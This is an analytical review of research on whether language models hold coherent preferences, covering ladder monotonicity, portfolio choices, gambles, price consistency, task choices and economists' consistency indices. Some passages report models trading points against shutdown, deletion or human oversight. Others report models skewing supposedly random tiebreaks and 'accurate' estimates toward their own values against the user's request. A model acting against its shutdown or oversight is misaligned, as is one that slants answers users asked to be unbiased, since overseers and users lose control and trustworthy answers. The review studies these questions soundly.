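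Curves that stay near 0 or 1 easily pass the monotonicity test. If every version of an outcome beats the comparison every time, all seven win rates are 100% and the curve can't fall. Such a curve is perfectly coherent but barely tests the model. With reasoning, 80.1% of Claude Opus 4.6's curves were strictly monotonic, but a separate test found a significant rise in only 58%. At least 22% of its curves therefore passed without a significant rise, so the model's high score may be due in large part to lopsided comparisons.

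Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve matches the nearest one that only rises or only falls. The average R² was 0.932, where 1 is a perfect match. Noise alone wouldn't produce such a high figure, since seven unrelated, normally distributed values would give an average R² of at most 0.53. But the measure can't establish that the curves go the right way, because a model that liked each improved outcome less than the one before it would also score 1.

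This ambiguity affects how we read GLM-4.5 Base's score of 10.1%. Small falls in mostly rising curves seem to explain the score better than strong trends in the wrong direction, which is the researchers' explanation. A test that detects only rising trends was significant for 87.4% of the model's curves. The researchers also calculated this model's choices from token probabilities, which rarely tie exactly, so even a tiny fall would count.

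The right baseline is a simulated chooser with one fixed utility for each of the seven steps and each of the 30 comparison outcomes, where the steps' utilities rise along the ladder. Researchers could fit these 37 numbers, plus a bonus for the option listed first, to a model's 210 win rates for that ladder, then simulate twenty answers per pairing and calculate the percentage of curves that pass. If a model scores 60% and its simulated counterpart scores 62%, the results show almost no incoherence. If the counterpart scores 98%, most of the model's failures reflect real incoherence.

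The simulated noise should match how much the model's answers vary between identical requests. If researchers instead chose the noise level that best fits all the win rates, they would count sensitivity to wording as noise, even though detecting it is part of the test's purpose. The two noise levels could differ greatly here, because the models ran at temperature zero and should mostly have given the same answer to identical requests. A model that always repeats its answer has win rates of 0, 50% or 100%, depending on whether it picks the ladder outcome in neither order, one order or both. A constant bonus for whichever option comes first wouldn't make the win rate fall, since it would still go from 0 to 50% to 100% as the ladder outcome's utility rose. Any fall would have to come from something about the particular step and comparison.

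Ajayi and colleagues define a noise check that resamples each curve 2,000 times, but they don't report its results. The check also resamples from the observed win rates instead of from a coherent chooser. A flat curve at 50% would stay in order in only about one resample in 560, so the check would wrongly classify it as incoherent.

Another argument that the failures aren't noise is that they are concentrated in certain subjects. Models with reasoning averaged 89% on life and species but 43% on religion. However, noise causes the most failures where the options are close in value, and close comparisons may not be spread evenly across subjects. The religion category also has only one ladder, compared with four for life and species.

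### Features that shouldn't matter

In the portfolio experiments, the models responded coherently to returns and risks, but their choices also depended on how the researchers presented the portfolios. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that all twelve models passed every test of monotonicity, meaning that they were more likely to pick a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk than the inferior one. After the researchers corrected for option order, a utility function with a single risk-aversion parameter also explained 89% to 98% of the variation in the logit gaps of the seven models whose logits were available.

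When both options were the same portfolio, most models strongly favoured one label. Nine of the twelve scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, where 1 means a 50–50 split. This bias makes no difference to a user here, because either answer leads to the same portfolio, but it shows that a model can strongly favour "A" in one presentation without preferring either option.

The scores for independence of irrelevant alternatives ranged from 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. A score of 0.122 means that adding a third, clearly worse portfolio changes the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15, compared with 1.17 for a score of 0.920. The paper links low scores on this test to low reflexivity, but the correlation across its twelve models is only about 0.24.

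Decisiveness explains the pattern better. The index depends on the absolute change in log-odds, so a model with very large logit gaps can score badly even if the extra option changes those gaps by only a small fraction. Among the seven open-weight models, the rank correlation between this score and how strongly the logits respond to differences in utility is −0.96. A low score therefore doesn't show that irrelevant options often change the model's choice.

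Decisive models don't always fail, though. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to be nearly risk-neutral, which made its logits about 26 times as responsive to utility, and it still scored 0.948. Its reflexivity rose from 0.836 to 0.994. Both kinds of sensitivity to presentation therefore seem to be trainable, at least for portfolios.

### Choices between gambles

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models maximise expected utility. They asked models to compare gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, with other options, and used the answers to fit a utility to each gamble. If a model maximises expected utility, a gamble's fitted utility should equal the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The average difference between the two shrank as models became more capable.

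Models with higher MMLU scores also tended to have smaller errors when they had to judge the probabilities themselves (the correlation between score and error was −0.68). For example, a model's utility for a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 should equal the average of its utilities for each possible Democratic winner, weighted by how likely that person is to be the winner if a Democrat wins.

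This result is more informative than a good fit to choices between outcomes that are certain. The fitting procedure doesn't force the gaps between utilities to match how the model values gambles, so agreement suggests that the gaps are meaningful. However, a model could also do well on 50–50 gambles by placing each one roughly halfway between its prizes, so a convincing test needs a wide range of odds.

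In a related test, the researchers used 20 scenarios in which two starting states, such as working hard, could each lead to either of two end states, such as getting promoted. In more capable models, the utility of a starting state more closely matched the expected utility of the end states it could lead to. The match disappeared when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making promotion less likely. They take this as evidence that the models value some outcomes as means to others.

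In the axiom tests by Tak and colleagues, some questions specify a goal and others leave it to the model. The score is the share of cases that satisfy the axioms. Models without reasoning scored so poorly that the researchers call using them in economic or game-theoretic settings "fundamentally ungrounded". This seems to conflict with the portfolio results, where the twelve models also answered without reasoning but their choices rarely formed cycles.

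The two findings are compatible if the failures mostly involve axioms other than transitivity, but an overall score for four axioms can't show whether they do. Continuity results are especially hard to interpret because any test on a finite set of options requires added assumptions. In the portfolio version, the researchers started with a portfolio the model ranked below a reference portfolio, gradually changed it into one the model ranked above the reference, and checked that the model's preference switched along the way. Their choice of endpoints made a switch almost certain, so the perfect scores on this test are weak evidence of coherence.

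A model can also follow expected utility when the odds are given and depart from it when they aren't. With reasoning, Qwen3-4B treated stated probabilities almost at face value and valued money almost linearly. Yet Tak and colleagues found that it strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance of winning the same prize. Expected utility can explain this if the model treats the unknown chance as below 50%, but not if the model would also prefer the known chance to a bet on the opposite outcome. Both unknown chances would then have to be below 50%, even though they must add up to 100%.

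### Prices that don't add up

A model's ranking can be transitive even when the amounts it would pay are inconsistent. Suppose a model would pay $20 to swap flight X for Y, $30 to swap Y for Z, and $40 to swap X for Z. Its ranking is transitive, with Z first, Y second and X last. But if it would also accept $40 to swap Z back for X, a trader can charge it $50 to go from X to Y to Z, pay it $40 to go back to X, and keep $10.

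In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the preferences of a user described in the prompt, rather than the models' own. They asked for the most the user would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel room. They also presented two priced offers and asked how much the price of one would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

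If a model's estimates of what a user would pay for each option and its direct comparisons of the options reflect the same dollar values, they have to agree. Suppose a model says that a user would pay up to $200 for one room and $260 for another. If the rooms cost $180 and $220, the user gains $20 from the first and $40 from the second, so the second could cost $20 more before the user became indifferent. A model that answers $45 when asked directly how much more the second could cost is inconsistent, even though both answers imply that the user prefers the second room.

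The researchers sent each question in fifteen separate requests and looked for the dollar values that best fitted the average answers. They tested nine combinations of product and user description. Five models failed the consistency test for all nine, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it for four. The typical error was 2% to 6% of the listed prices for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

The experimental design could explain part of this gap. For each user description, the researchers fitted values for three hotel rooms to 23 questions, whereas for flights they fitted values for 19 items to 38 questions. Having more values to adjust makes a close fit easier.

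Most disagreements between the two kinds of question didn't change which offer came out ahead. Ford and colleagues found that the amounts differed significantly in 42% to 87.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, but the favoured offer differed by more than sampling error could explain in only 2% to 12.5%.

These results count against using a model's numerical answers to one kind of question to predict its answers to another. They aren't direct evidence against attributing a utility function to the model itself, since an employee who misjudges a customer's budget may still have perfectly coherent preferences. The study can't establish whether the models are less consistent than the users they stand in for, because the researchers didn't run the test on people, whose stated prices also depend on the form of the question.

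### Scale and reasoning

Mazeika and colleagues found that coherence increases with scale, but Ajayi and colleagues found no such trend. In the GPT-5.4 family without reasoning, strict monotonicity was 25.3% for Nano, 54.1% for Mini and 41.3% for the full model. Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than all three, at 60.0%. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that training small models to imitate larger ones may make them more coherent, though they haven't tested this.

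The studies probably disagree partly because they tested different ranges of models. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, which may struggle to follow the question. In the ladder study, the smallest model with a published size had 3 billion parameters and picked the better version in 90.8% of direct comparisons. Coherence could rise quickly as models learn to understand the options, then depend little on size.

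Larger models can also do better on one coherence condition and worse on another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that the larger Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models were more transitive than the smaller ones but scored lower on reflexivity and on independence of irrelevant alternatives. Moving from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised Llama's transitivity from 0.994 to 1.000, lowered its reflexivity from 0.836 to 0.269, and made its logits about four times as responsive to utility. More decisive choices create fewer accidental cycles, but the same logit gap between identical portfolios then produces a more lopsided choice unless something else offsets it.

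Reasoning before answering has a more consistent effect. It raised strict monotonicity for five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, and it raised compliance with the axioms in the tests by Tak and colleagues.

| Model | Curves that never fall, without → with reasoning | Curves with a significant rise, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
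| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

The share of curves with a significant rise fell for all six models. We would expect this if reasoning made the models more decisive, because more curves would then stay near 0 or 1 and pass automatically. For GPT-5.4 Nano, the 9-point fall is much smaller than the 33-point gain, so flatter curves probably explain only part of the improvement. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Nemotron, the fall is larger than the gain, and the evidence that reasoning made their preferences more coherent is weak. The models may also have reasoned at very different lengths, because the researchers capped output at 150 or 200 tokens for the GPT-5.4 models and at 3,000 for the others.

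### Why the verdicts differ

Llama 3.1 8B took part in both the portfolio and the ladder experiments, so we can compare the tests on a single model. It had a transitivity score of 0.994 and never favoured an inferior portfolio. On the ladders it picked the better version in 95.9% of direct comparisons, but only 60.0% of its curves were strictly monotonic. The model looks coherent when we test which of two options it prefers, but much less so when we test whether the strength of its preferences changes in the right order. Dollar amounts are an even stricter test, because they have to add up exactly.

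How coherent a model's choices look also depends on the options it is given. A Bradley-Terry chooser answers from fixed utilities plus noise. If three outcomes are spaced 4 units of utility apart, its single answers to the three pairs form a cycle about once in 1,500 times. If they are spaced half a unit apart, the answers form a cycle about once in five times. Mazeika and colleagues' list runs from receiving $10 to an asteroid devastating the Earth, so random triples from it include many easy comparisons. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close by design. The same model can therefore show very few cycles in a study that uses random triples and many small reversals in one that uses a ladder.

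Averaging a model's answers over both orders of each pair removes some inconsistencies before researchers test for them. Suppose a model is nearly indifferent among a kayak, a horse and a storage account, and always picks whichever comes first. If a researcher lists the kayak before the horse, the horse before the account and the account before the kayak, the model's choices form a cycle. If the researcher reverses only the last pair, they form a consistent ranking. Combining both orders of every pair gives three ties. The studies of outcomes, ladders and portfolios all combine the two orders before testing transitivity or monotonicity, so their results describe the preferences that remain after the position bias cancels out. A user who asks each question only once gets answers that still include this bias.

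These differences reconcile most of the findings, but probably not all. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the better version in 98.2% of direct comparisons, yet a fifth of its curves fell at some point. Ajayi and colleagues report that models' win rates were generally close to 0 or 1. If the answers really varied little between identical requests, sampling error can't explain most of these failures. More likely, the value the model gives an outcome depends partly on what it is compared with, as happened when a third asset changed the odds between two portfolios. A single utility function can still predict most of such a model's choices, but it will miss some however many times researchers repeat the questions.

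## Whether fitted utilities predict what models do

Most of the utilities in these studies are fitted to answers about hypothetical outcomes. A model that picks a kayak over a horse, for example, receives neither. The model may therefore be judging consistently which outcomes are better, without those judgments affecting anything else it does.

Whether fitted utilities predict what a model does matters to both sides of the dispute about coherence. The rational-pattern account supports attributing preferences to a model only if those preferences help explain what it does besides answering surveys. A money pump works only on a model that would give something up to get the option it picks.

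### The same preferences in other formats

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models also choose the highest-utility outcome when they answer in their own words. For example, they asked which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire if it could save only one. They scored each model by the share of questions on which it named the option with the highest fitted utility. This share rose with scale and exceeded 60% for the largest models.

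If each question has many possible answers, 60% is far above chance, especially since naming the second-best option counts as a miss. Utilities fitted to "A" or "B" answers therefore seem to predict free-text answers too. But the model is still only stating a choice in a hypothetical scenario. It might also favour the museum's most famous painting in both formats because that is the expected answer. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that larger models increasingly use their utilities to guide decisions, which is a stronger claim than this test can support.

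In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had models play a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points. The model is prompted to maximise its points. In five scenarios, picking 3 also brings a penalty with a severity from 0 to 10. Depending on the scenario, the penalty is less computing power, restricted capabilities, shutdown, human oversight or a risk of deletion. In a sixth scenario, picking 2 earns the model free time. A model that weighs shutdown against points might pick 3 when the shutdown is short and a lower number when it is long.

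The researchers ran eight models 50 times at each severity. Only five of the 48 combinations of model and scenario met their standard for a coherent trade-off, and 26 showed no trade-off. They conclude that current systems lack unified preference structures.

These numbers probably make the models look less coherent than they are. A model that always picks 3 violates none of the axioms, since it may care more about points, or about following the instruction to maximise them, than about avoiding shutdown. The standard for a coherent trade-off also requires that the share of 3s never rise as the penalty grows. If the true share fell from 100% to 0% in ten equal steps, with 50 answers at each severity, sampling error alone would cause at least one rise more than half the time. GPT-4o's share of 3s varied by 90 percentage points with the severity of the capability restriction, yet the researchers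 classified this as a weak trade-off because the change wasn't steady.

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether models avoid penalties only to earn more points later, by telling them that the current round was the last. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, which suggests that it wasn't avoiding penalties for the sake of future points. GPT-5's response to capability restrictions was no longer statistically significant, which the researchers take as partial support for the idea that it avoids restrictions to earn points later. However, the estimated effect of severity fell only from −0.20 to −0.16, and most of the lost significance is explained by the smaller sample, which had ten answers per severity instead of 50.

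No model lost computing power or was deleted, so the game still measures responses to a description.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) replaced imaginary outcomes with real work. They gave 20 models pairs of tasks and told them to name their choice on the first line and then do the chosen task. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as writing metaphors. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer. In the third, they chose between professional tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark.

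Models generally picked the shorter version more often for tedious jobs than for creative ones of similar length, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking. According to the fitted ratings, models would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time.

More capable models had fewer cycles, as in the survey by Mazeika and colleagues. For the choices between questions, the rank correlation between capability and cycle rate was −0.65. But Wang and colleagues randomised the order of each pair and counted cycles in the raw choices, so a model that always picked the first option would produce cycles in about 25% of triples. Without the six models that had the strongest position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.43 and was no longer significant. For the professional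 tasks, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.22. Wang and colleagues prefer the full results because position bias is also incoherent. That is reasonable for measuring overall consistency, but position bias violates invariance, so the full results are weaker evidence that preferences become more transitive as capability increases.

Wang and colleagues call these preferences revealed rather than stated because the choice determines what the model has to do next. They compare their design to economics experiments in which people receive the option they choose, so someone who misreports a preference ends up with an option they like less.

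The comparison holds only in part. Someone who asks for tea when she wants coffee gets the wrong drink, but a model that picks the tedious job is worse off only if it already cares which job it does, and that is what the experiment is supposed to establish. The model also still chooses by answering "A" or "B" to a question, and two of the three prompts ask outright which option it prefers. It may pick a task just because it expects to do it well.

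Still, requiring the model to do the task it chooses improves on the kayak question. Both tasks are in the prompt and the model produces the work, so it doesn't need to believe in an imaginary outcome. Its choice also changes what the user gets. Researchers could test whether the work affects the choice by asking for the same choices without requiring any work. If the answers stayed the same, the requirement would make the setting more realistic but wouldn't reveal anything beyond what stated choices show.

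The study's best evidence of consistency across different behaviours comes from essays the models wrote without an assigned topic. An annotating model labelled 84% of the 400 essays "contemplative". The researchers then had a language model write questions that could have prompted such essays, and mixed them with questions from Quora. Nearly every model preferred the essay-based questions to every other category, often by a wide margin. What models write without an assigned topic therefore helps predict which questions they choose. However, a model wrote all the essay-based questions and people wrote the others, so part of the preference could be for the way models phrase questions.

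### Working for a preferred outcome

If fitted utilities predict what a model does, the model should work harder to bring about outcomes it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested this with seven models whose fitted utilities had predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The outcomes were political policies or numbers of lives saved from a particular country, religion or animal species.

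The models wrote essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and English translations of Chinese passages. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. For each comparison, the model wrote one entry for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and one for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which entry was better without knowing the outcomes.

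Excluding ties, the entries for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48.7% to 53.6%). Larger differences in utility didn't reliably lead to more wins, and letting the models reason before writing their essays made no difference. On a set of coding problems, models solved 57.7% when offered a preferred outcome, 59.5% when offered a less preferred one and 57.3% when offered nothing.

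This result would mean little if the models couldn't write any better or the judges couldn't tell the difference. Zhou and Ackerman therefore tried other changes to the prompt. When they urged the model to try its hardest, its entries won 76.8% of comparisons with entries from the ordinary prompt. When they called it "world-class" instead of "skilled", its entries won 61.2%. Entries for preferred outcomes won only 48.6% of comparisons with entries from the same ordinary prompt, so the models could have done better.

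The confidence interval makes an average advantage of more than about four percentage points unlikely, compared with 27 points for the exhortation. Results for individual models and tasks are less certain because the judges called more than half of the 8,400 comparisons ties, leaving an average of 138 for each of the 28 combinations of model and task. After correction for testing so many combinations, each typically needed a win rate of about 63% to be significant. None reached significance, but this is weaker evidence than the overall average.

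In another control, the sponsor promised to fund something harmful, and the entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no stated outcome. Zhou and Ackerman chose these harmful outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, but didn't measure their utilities. If the models rank them far below everything else, models do write worse for outcomes they strongly oppose, and the null result applies only to a narrower range of outcomes. In three of the four kinds of outcome used for that result, even the less preferred option saved at least one life. But a trained resistance to harmful requests could explain the worse writing equally well.

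It is also unclear how a model with these utilities should behave. If effort doesn't lower its utility, it should write its best entry for any outcome it values at all, so the choice of outcome wouldn't matter. But then urging it to try harder shouldn't help much either, unless the urging also tells it something about what the judges want. If effort does lower its utility, a better prize should justify more effort. The results don't fit either case well, though they would make sense if the models doubted that the sponsor existed, because a model that thinks the competition is fictional has no reason to work harder for any prize.

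The experiment therefore counts against treating fitted utilities as incentives in ordinary writing. It is weaker evidence that the models have no preferences, since a professional translator may work equally carefully whether or not she likes the client.

### Preferences that leak into other answers

Preferences can also influence a model when the user wants an unbiased answer. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, the same models had to choose at random between two activities for a user who wanted a tiebreaker. For the GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models, how often a model picked an activity correlated with its stated preference. The correlation remained when the models had access to a clock they could have used to choose at random.

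This is better evidence than another survey because nobody asked for the model's preference the second time, and expressing it went against the user's request. The preference also affected the model's advice about activities that the user would do.

In another experiment, the user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes and mentions a bet. The user will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold, and to a bad one otherwise. Other prompts reverse the rule. Most models' estimates shifted towards whichever side of the threshold helped the good cause. Betley and colleagues infer the models' moral values partly from this shift, so the experiment doesn't test whether utilities measured beforehand predict the shift. They also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the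 recipient.

These results may be compatible with the null result on writing. The giraffe estimate alone determines where the donation goes, and the true number is uncertain enough that many estimates are defensible. The money transfer also benefits the recipient directly. An essay helps only if it wins a competition, and no single decision in writing it determines whether it wins. Researchers could test this explanation by using the outcomes from Zhou and Ackerman's experiment as the donations in the giraffe question.

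### Stated and revealed costs in medical decisions

Researchers can also ask a model to describe its values and then check the description against its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues did this for medical diagnosis in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026). For each patient, a model estimated the probability of a disease. In response to a separate request, it diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The researchers found the relative penalties for a false alarm, a missed disease and a deferral that best explained its decisions.

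For example, suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed disease and 0.3 for deferring. If the probability of disease is p, the expected penalty is 1 − p for diagnosing it, 4p for ruling it out and 0.3 for deferring. The model should diagnose the disease if p is above 0.7, rule it out if p is below 0.075, and defer in between.

The table shows how many of each model's actual decisions matched the decisions implied by different sets of costs.

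| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with the model's own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the models are substantially but imperfectly consistent in their decisions and poor at describing the trade-offs behind them. All of them tended to describe a missed disease as worse, relative to a false alarm, than their decisions implied. The trade-offs that GPT-5 with minimal reasoning described matched fewer of its decisions than picking one of the three options at random would have.

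The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers chose them to match these decisions, but there are too few adjustable numbers for this to explain the largest gaps. A close match can also be uninformative, because some models deferred almost every time in some settings, and a very low cost of deferring fits those decisions however the model weighs false alarms and missed diseases.

Putting the model's own probability estimate in the prompt made its decisions more consistent (last column), but it also raised the fitted cost of deferral relative to mistakes. The model received no new medical evidence, yet it acted as if it valued the possible results differently. Supplying the correct probabilities had a similar effect. The researchers' predictions of how much the model's decisions would improve had a correlation of −0.26 with the actual improvement when they assumed its costs stayed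 the same, and 0.75 when they refitted the costs to the new decisions.

### Coherence within and across kinds of behaviour

GPT-5 with high reasoning was coherent within one kind of question but not across kinds. When the prompt included the model's own probability estimate, a single set of costs explained every decision. Those costs differed from the ones that best explained its decisions without the estimate, and from the ones it stated. A different utility function may fit each set of choices, so a good fit to one set doesn't show that the same function fits the others.

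*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar difference between one-off questions and strategic games. The preferences fitted to the questions put more weight on a partner's payoff and on the environment than those inferred from the games, but both put almost no weight on inequality. Hung similarly found that only a small part of the differences between models' preferences would carry over to a new prompt type.

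Preferences seem to carry over best when the model again has to choose something, such as a painting, a question or an activity. They carry over less reliably to how well it writes or how it describes its own priorities. On the rational-pattern account, this supports attributing a tendency to favour certain options, which explains more than the results of a single survey. It gives much less support to attributing a desire that the model would pursue by any available means.

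The difference also affects what a money-pump test should check, because a model with no cycle in any one format could still lose money. Suppose a model prefers the kayak to the horse when it compares them directly, but prices the kayak at $500 and the horse at $520. Starting with the horse, it pays a cent to swap it for the kayak, sells the kayak for $500 and buys back the horse for $520. It has lost $20.01, although its direct comparison and its prices each give a consistent ranking.

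## How much incoherence an attribution can tolerate

A list of 500 outcomes contains 500 × 499 × 498 ÷ 6 = 20,708,500 triples. If a model gives one fixed answer for each pair and 1% of the triples are cycles, it has about 207,000 cycles. The 1% rate is slightly above the one Mazeika and colleagues estimated for their largest models from a random sample of triples. A ranking fitted to such answers may still predict nearly all of them. But a trader who picks three outcomes at random will find a cycle about once in a hundred attempts, compared with once in 20.7 million for a model with only one cycle.

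### Cycles, wrong answers and stakes

Suppose two models each rank five outcomes from A (best) to E (worst), but each gives one answer that doesn't fit. The first picks C over A, which makes one of the ten triples a cycle. The second picks E over A, which makes three triples cycles, because B, C and D all lie between A and E. By cycle count, the second model is three times as incoherent, yet in both cases dropping one answer restores a ranking. The second model's mistake is also easier to locate, because all three cycles include the choice between A and E, whereas any of the three answers in the first model's cycle could be to blame. But if the outcomes are evenly spaced in utility, picking E over A gives up twice as much utility as picking C over A.

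On a list of 500 outcomes, very different models can have a cycle rate of about 1%.

| How the model departs from a ranking | Cycles | Answers the ranking gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It picks each of the bottom 21 outcomes over each of the top 21 | 202,000 | 441 (0.4%) |
| It gets each pair wrong with a probability of 1% | 205,000 | 1,250 (1.0%) |
| It flips a coin for every pair among 172 outcomes on one subject | 208,000 | 7,350 (5.9%) |

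In the first row, each of the 21 × 21 = 441 wrong answers forms a cycle with each of the 458 outcomes in between. The ranking predicts 99.6% of this model's answers but gets the highest-stakes choices wrong, such as one between a devastating asteroid and a fall in poverty. The model in the last row has no ranking for a third of the list, yet a fitted ranking would still predict 94% of its answers, well above the 85% threshold that Zhou and Ackerman used. Researchers should therefore check the fit for each subject separately.

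### The economists' indices

Economists have measured inconsistency for decades, mostly in data on purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out cycles of these preferences in which at least one rejected basket cost less than the one bought instead. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing utility function explains it.

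Echenique (2021), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, gives an example of a violation, which we can scale up to a budget of $10 a week. In week one, apples cost 50 cents and loaves cost $1, and the shopper buys four apples and eight loaves. In week two the prices are the other way round, and the shopper buys ten apples. The ten apples would have cost only $5 in week one, and the first basket would have cost only $8 in week two, so each basket is revealed preferred to the other. Economists could measure this inconsistency in several ways:

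- Afriat's efficiency index measures how far we have to shrink the budgets before the cycle disappears. With anything less than $8 in week two, the shopper couldn't have afforded the first basket, so the index is 0.80. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1.
- The Houtman-Maks index, as *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index* (2026) defines it, is the smallest share of observations we have to remove to make the rest consistent. Here it is one of two, or 50%. Some economists report the share that remains instead.
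- The money-pump index measures what a trader could extract. The trader buys each basket in the week when it is cheap, for $5 and $8, and sells it to the shopper for $10. The profit is $7, or 35% of the shopper's spending.
- The minimum cost index measures the cheapest way to break every cycle. Ignoring the week-two preference, which rests on a price difference of $2, costs 10% of the $20 the shopper spent.

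Forced choices between outcomes have no prices or budgets, so only the Houtman-Maks index applies to them directly. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for a similar reason, because Afriat's index needs a natural point to shrink each budget towards. In a survey of a language model, the index is the smallest share of answers we have to drop so that the rest fit a consistent ranking. This share is hard to compute exactly for a long list of outcomes, but the share of answers that any fitted ranking gets wrong is an upper limit.

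The choice of index can also affect whether one agent counts as more consistent than another. Echenique imagines two shoppers who each switch between a "Jekyll" and a "Hyde" set of preferences. Alice acts on Hyde's preferences in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have an Afriat score of 0.80, because that index depends on how severe the conflict is, not how often it occurs. The Houtman-Maks index separates them, because we need to drop only one of Alice's ten purchases to make the rest consistent, but five of Bob's. We would want the same distinction between a model that departs from its usual ranking in one conversation out of ten and a model that has no usual ranking.

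Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, prove that no index of consistency can be both accurate and continuous when the data are purchases and the utility functions are continuous and increasing. An accurate index gives a perfect score only to consistent data, and a continuous one never jumps when the data change very slightly. Afriat's index is continuous but can miss a violation, while the Houtman-Maks index is accurate but can jump. The theorem doesn't cover forced choices from a finite list, but similar jumps can occur when researchers turn choice frequencies into majority preferences. If a model picks the kayak over the horse 51% of the time in one survey and 49% in the next, the majority preference reverses, which can create or remove a cycle.

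### Cut-offs and random answers

Economists often treat an Afriat score of 0.95 as good enough. According to Echenique, the economist Hal Varian suggested this number for "sentimental reasons", because it is familiar from significance tests, and acknowledged that it had no real basis. Language model researchers also have to choose their own cut-offs. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), which studies preferences between films, requires a model to be at least 95% consistent when it answers the same question ten times at temperature zero. It also requires an average rank correlation above 0.80 between rankings from five separate runs. Stating the cut-offs prevents researchers from quietly changing them to suit the results, but it doesn't show that the cut-offs are right.

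The share of a model's pairwise choices that fit the best single ranking means little unless we know what random choices would score. With three outcomes, random choices form a consistent ranking three times in four, and otherwise two of the three choices fit one, so the average score is 92%. With 500 outcomes, random choices would almost certainly score no more than about 60%. A score of 92% is therefore strong evidence of structure with 500 outcomes, but it is what we would expect by chance with three.

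The same caution applies to scores from budget tasks. Andrews cites a 2023 experiment by Yiting Chen and colleagues in which GPT-3.5's average Afriat score exceeded 0.997 in all four kinds of task, higher than people's scores in comparable experiments. But each task had only two goods and a fairly small number of budgets, and more goods and budgets would give the model more chances to make inconsistent choices.

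Researchers have to compare a fitted utility function with simple rules as well as with chance, because a simple rule can produce perfectly consistent answers. For example, if a model always picks the outcome that comes first alphabetically, its choices never form a cycle.

### People as a benchmark

Goldstein suggests that behaving as coherently as people do might be enough for a model to fit our ordinary concepts of belief and desire. The standard is attractive because we already accept that people have preferences, but applying it requires measuring how coherent people are.

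In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues had 1,182 Dutch adults divide points between two accounts 25 times, at different exchange rates. Each account had an equal chance of being the only one to pay out. The average Afriat score was 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove a participant's inconsistencies. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 93 students and staff at Berkeley, the average was 0.954, even though the participants made 50 choices and so had more opportunities to be inconsistent.

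These averages depend on what counts as inconsistency. Someone who always puts every point into the same account gets a perfect score, even when that account is the more expensive one. Since both accounts are equally likely to pay, swapping them shouldn't matter. When Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each choice to the data, the average fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Researchers studying language models similarly have to decide whether to count a preference for whichever option is labeled "A" as incoherence.

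Human consistency also varies with the setting. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 1,055 people's choices in a similar experiment with two years of their supermarket purchases of meat and vegetables. Consistency scores in the two settings were uncorrelated on every index used. In a second experiment, with 302 other shoppers, each person's scores on tasks about risk, sharing and food were moderately correlated. There is therefore no single human rate of coherence that a model could match, and a fair comparison has to give people and models the same questions.

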